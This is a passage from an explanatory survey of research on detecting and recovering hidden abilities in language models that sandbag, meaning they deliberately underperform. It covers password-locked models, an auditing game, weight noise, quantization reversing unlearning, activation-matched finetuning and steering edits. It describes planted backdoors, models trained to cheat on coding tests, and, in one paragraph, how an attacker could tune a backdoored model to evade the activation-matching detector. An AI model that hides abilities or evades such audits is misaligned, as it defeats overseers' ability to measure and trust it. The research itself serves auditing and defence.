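Relearning can bring back a deleted ability, but the training data may supply part of what returns. Random noise and rounding carry no information about the ability, so if disturbing the weights with either one makes a model much better at a task, the ability was probably already there. Researchers try these disturbances, along with fine-tuning, on models that sandbag, meaning they do badly at tasks they are able to do well.

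### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that it coded like a 1-billion-parameter model without the password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger brings out the normal ability and the planted behaviour is the default. Researchers can measure the hidden ability in advance by testing the model with the password, so they know how much there is to recover.

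Fine-tuning without the password recovered most of the suppressed capability from very little data. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single good demonstration was often enough. A model can't learn to program from one example, so the demonstration must have released an ability that was already there. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, lifted the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but not to their full ability.

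Unlocking one ability also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. That suggests the locks shared some machinery.

### An audit with planted sandbaggers

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem adversarial. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming. Two were, both built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained to imitate one with 8 billion:

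- Cedar underperformed on many tests unless the prompt began with a string of reserved tokens.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its "password" was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The blue team read transcripts, varied prompts and tested activations for signs of deception, and classified one of the five models correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Once it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

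Recovering the ability was much easier than detecting the suppression. One correct demonstration of a test restored full performance on that test in both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time during the game, so it tried this on Oak's hacking challenges only afterward. Oak gained about 35 points there, but its password adds only 13, so much of the gain was ordinary improvement. One harmless model also gained 10 points on science questions after the same treatment, so a higher score doesn't prove that anything was suppressed.

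Training Cedar on one test usually improved it on others, but Oak's hacking ability stayed suppressed after training on other tasks. When only a specific ability is suppressed, then, an auditor needs a demonstration of the right task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore suppressed abilities in either one.

### Random noise

In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. An auditor adds random noise to the model's weights and repeats the test, trying several noise levels and several random draws. Noise should make an ordinary model perform worse, but a sandbagging model sometimes improves. The proposed explanation is that the suppression is more fragile than the ability, so moderate noise breaks the suppression and leaves most of the ability intact.

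The usual score is the improvement ratio,

$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma}\,\text{accuracy at noise level } \sigma}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

If a model scores 30% without noise and 28%, 45% and 10% at three noise levels, the ratio of its best noisy score to its noiseless score is 1.5. Taking the best of several noisy scores also pushes this ratio above 1 by chance, even in a model with no suppressed capabilities.

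Taylor and colleagues typically saw ratios of about 2 when a prompt had told the model to underperform. In Cedar and Oak, where training had installed the suppression, the average was only 1.094 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is smaller than the reported spread around either average, so it says little about any single model. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, yet noise also raised its scores when the password was present. (The team used a low-rank form of noise, which may have affected the results.)

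*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested noise on four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters that had been prompted to answer badly. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning trained small add-on matrices on correct answers.

| Model | Told to underperform | With noise | With fine-tuning |
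|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 74.5% |

Adding noise worked as well as fine-tuning on Qwen but did not improve GPT-OSS. Llama's results had a spread of 19 points across trials. Llama also started below chance, so guessing alone could explain its rise from 16.5% to 25%.

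Noise did worse on two password-locked Mistral models, where accuracy with noise was about 16%. With five worked examples in the prompt, one model reached 58% and the other 51%, so noise failed to reveal an ability that prompting could easily elicit. A large gain from noise is therefore good evidence of suppression, but the lack of a gain is only weak evidence that nothing is suppressed.

### Rounding the weights

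Developers often store weights with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization. A common version rounds each weight $w$ in a group to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.33 to 0.32.

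| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 8 bits | 0.33125 | 0.31875 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Quantizing to 4 bits erases a change of 0.01 in about nine weights out of ten. The others are so close to a rounding boundary that the change pushes them across it, and they jump by a whole step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, argue that quantizing a model erases much of what unlearning does. Unlearning usually changes the weights in very small steps to protect the model's other abilities. Three common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained at rates of up to 0.0003. Most weights therefore round to the same value before and after unlearning, so the quantized model resembles the one that still had the knowledge.

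Models unlearned with methods that try to protect ordinary ability retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, as expected from the arithmetic. With one method applied to the Harry Potter novels, rounding to 4 bits raised the score for word-for-word reproduction from 13.0 to 75.6. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.8 at full precision and 85.3 at 4 bits.

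The percentages need some care because the right baseline is above zero. A model that had never trained on the targeted news articles scored 33.1 on questions about them, compared with 63.9 for the original model. The recovery is still clear. At 4 bits, the four models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability scored between 50.1 and 53.7 on those questions, compared with 54.4 for the original and 36.0 for the model that had never seen the articles. Scores on news the models were meant to remember also rose, in one case from 23.1 to 45.8. Rounding undid both the unlearning and its side effects, as expected if it restores the old weights.

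In the example above, rounding to 4 bits sets every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero, so quantization also prunes small weights. Knowledge that comes back after quantization can't have depended much on the exact values of the smallest weights.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make unlearning survive quantization by taking larger steps and updating only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. On the Harry Potter novels, this stopped most word-for-word recall at 4 bits, cutting one method's recall score from 66.0 to 0. It was less consistent at suppressing answers to questions about the books, and with one version the model's scores on tests of truthfulness and factual recall collapsed. Unlearning with JensUn, which Singh and colleagues tested at 8 and 4 bits, survives quantization better.

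Compression can also switch on hidden behaviour. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can build a model that looks harmless until someone prunes it, so a pruned model has to be tested again.

### Matching a clean model to a suspect one

All the probes so far need a test on which the model underperforms. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or what it does. Their method leaves the suspect model untouched and fine-tunes a different one:

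1. Choose a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor.
2. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations on them.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's in every layer, by minimizing the average of $\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert^2$ over the prompts $x$.
4. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

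The anchor model learns to copy how the suspect model processes ordinary prompts. It gets no training signal about behaviour that those prompts never elicit, so the two models should diverge when a prompt is close to the trigger.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Even prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter stood out, which would give an auditor a useful lead. The table shows how many standard deviations a group that provides such a lead scored above the average for harmless prompts. A score of 1.645 marks the top 5%.

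| Suspect | Telling group of prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | Harry Potter in general | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2, underperforms without a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tests | Prompts that disclose grading criteria | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | Sensitive Chinese politics | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek, possible political censorship | Sensitive Chinese politics | 0.9 |

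The OLMo result is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of that model's extra training concerned graded tasks, so the difference may reflect that training in general rather than the cheating. The researchers had also asked for a few prompt groups close to the triggers, but an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string, has no related prompts that could reveal it. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

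An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor. But in one of their runs, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts, a rate some attackers might accept in exchange for evading detection.

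The method shows which prompts cause unusual processing. It adds up the differences across all layers, so it doesn't show which neurons or directions are responsible.

### Where the suppression sits

More direct evidence about location comes from Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform on science questions, using prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In each layer, they took the average difference between the activations when the model answered honestly and when it underperformed, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $v$. They then changed a single coordinate of the running vector,

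$$h \;\mapsto\; h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $t$ is the average reading along $v$ when the model answers honestly. If the honest average is 4 and the underperforming model reads −3, the edit adds 7 along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

An edit at one well-chosen layer closed at least 70% of the accuracy gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The choice of layer matters because early layers write the signal to underperform, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. The edit must come late enough not to be overwritten but before the answer is determined. In one Llama model, the layers' contribution to the signal peaked at layer 15 and the answer formed around layer 22, and an edit worked anywhere from layer 11 to layer 19.

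Circuit breaking, a more thorough lock, trains a model so that, without the password, its activations across a band of layers point away from their original directions. Median recovery from a single edit was only about 2%. Inserting the stored attention signals from a password restored the ability completely, which showed that it was still intact. This was certain to work with the correct password, because it is mathematically the same as typing that password into the prompt. Surprisingly, signals from a wrong password in the same format worked just as well.

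Niyigaba and colleagues got a related result by removing attention heads. They compared honest and underperforming runs, found the heads that lost the most connections to the heads they normally vary with, and set a small share of them to zero at the last token of the prompt. This recovered more of the suppressed ability than removing random heads did on average, for all four models and all four ways of grouping the heads. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. Pruning can therefore release an ability, as in the example of the model that speaks Welsh but denies it. But they picked the heads by how their connections changed between two conditions, and a search for quiet heads might have picked others.

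These findings point to an intact ability suppressed by a small change, rather than an ability stored in quiet units. One coordinate can't hold the answers to hundreds of science questions, so the knowledge that came back after the edit must have been elsewhere in the network, in parts the model uses whenever it answers honestly. The suppression doesn't look dormant either. In a password-locked model, it is active whenever the password is missing, which includes practically every clean prompt a defender would use to measure activity. The parts that respond to the password would look idle on those prompts, so a defender who pruned dormant neurons might remove them and leave the suppression in place.

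It is unclear how far this extends beyond deliberately built locks. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training. Most of the locks were also trained into finished models, and such late training may change a network only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task by training locked models from scratch, and fine-tuning unlocked them in broadly the same way.
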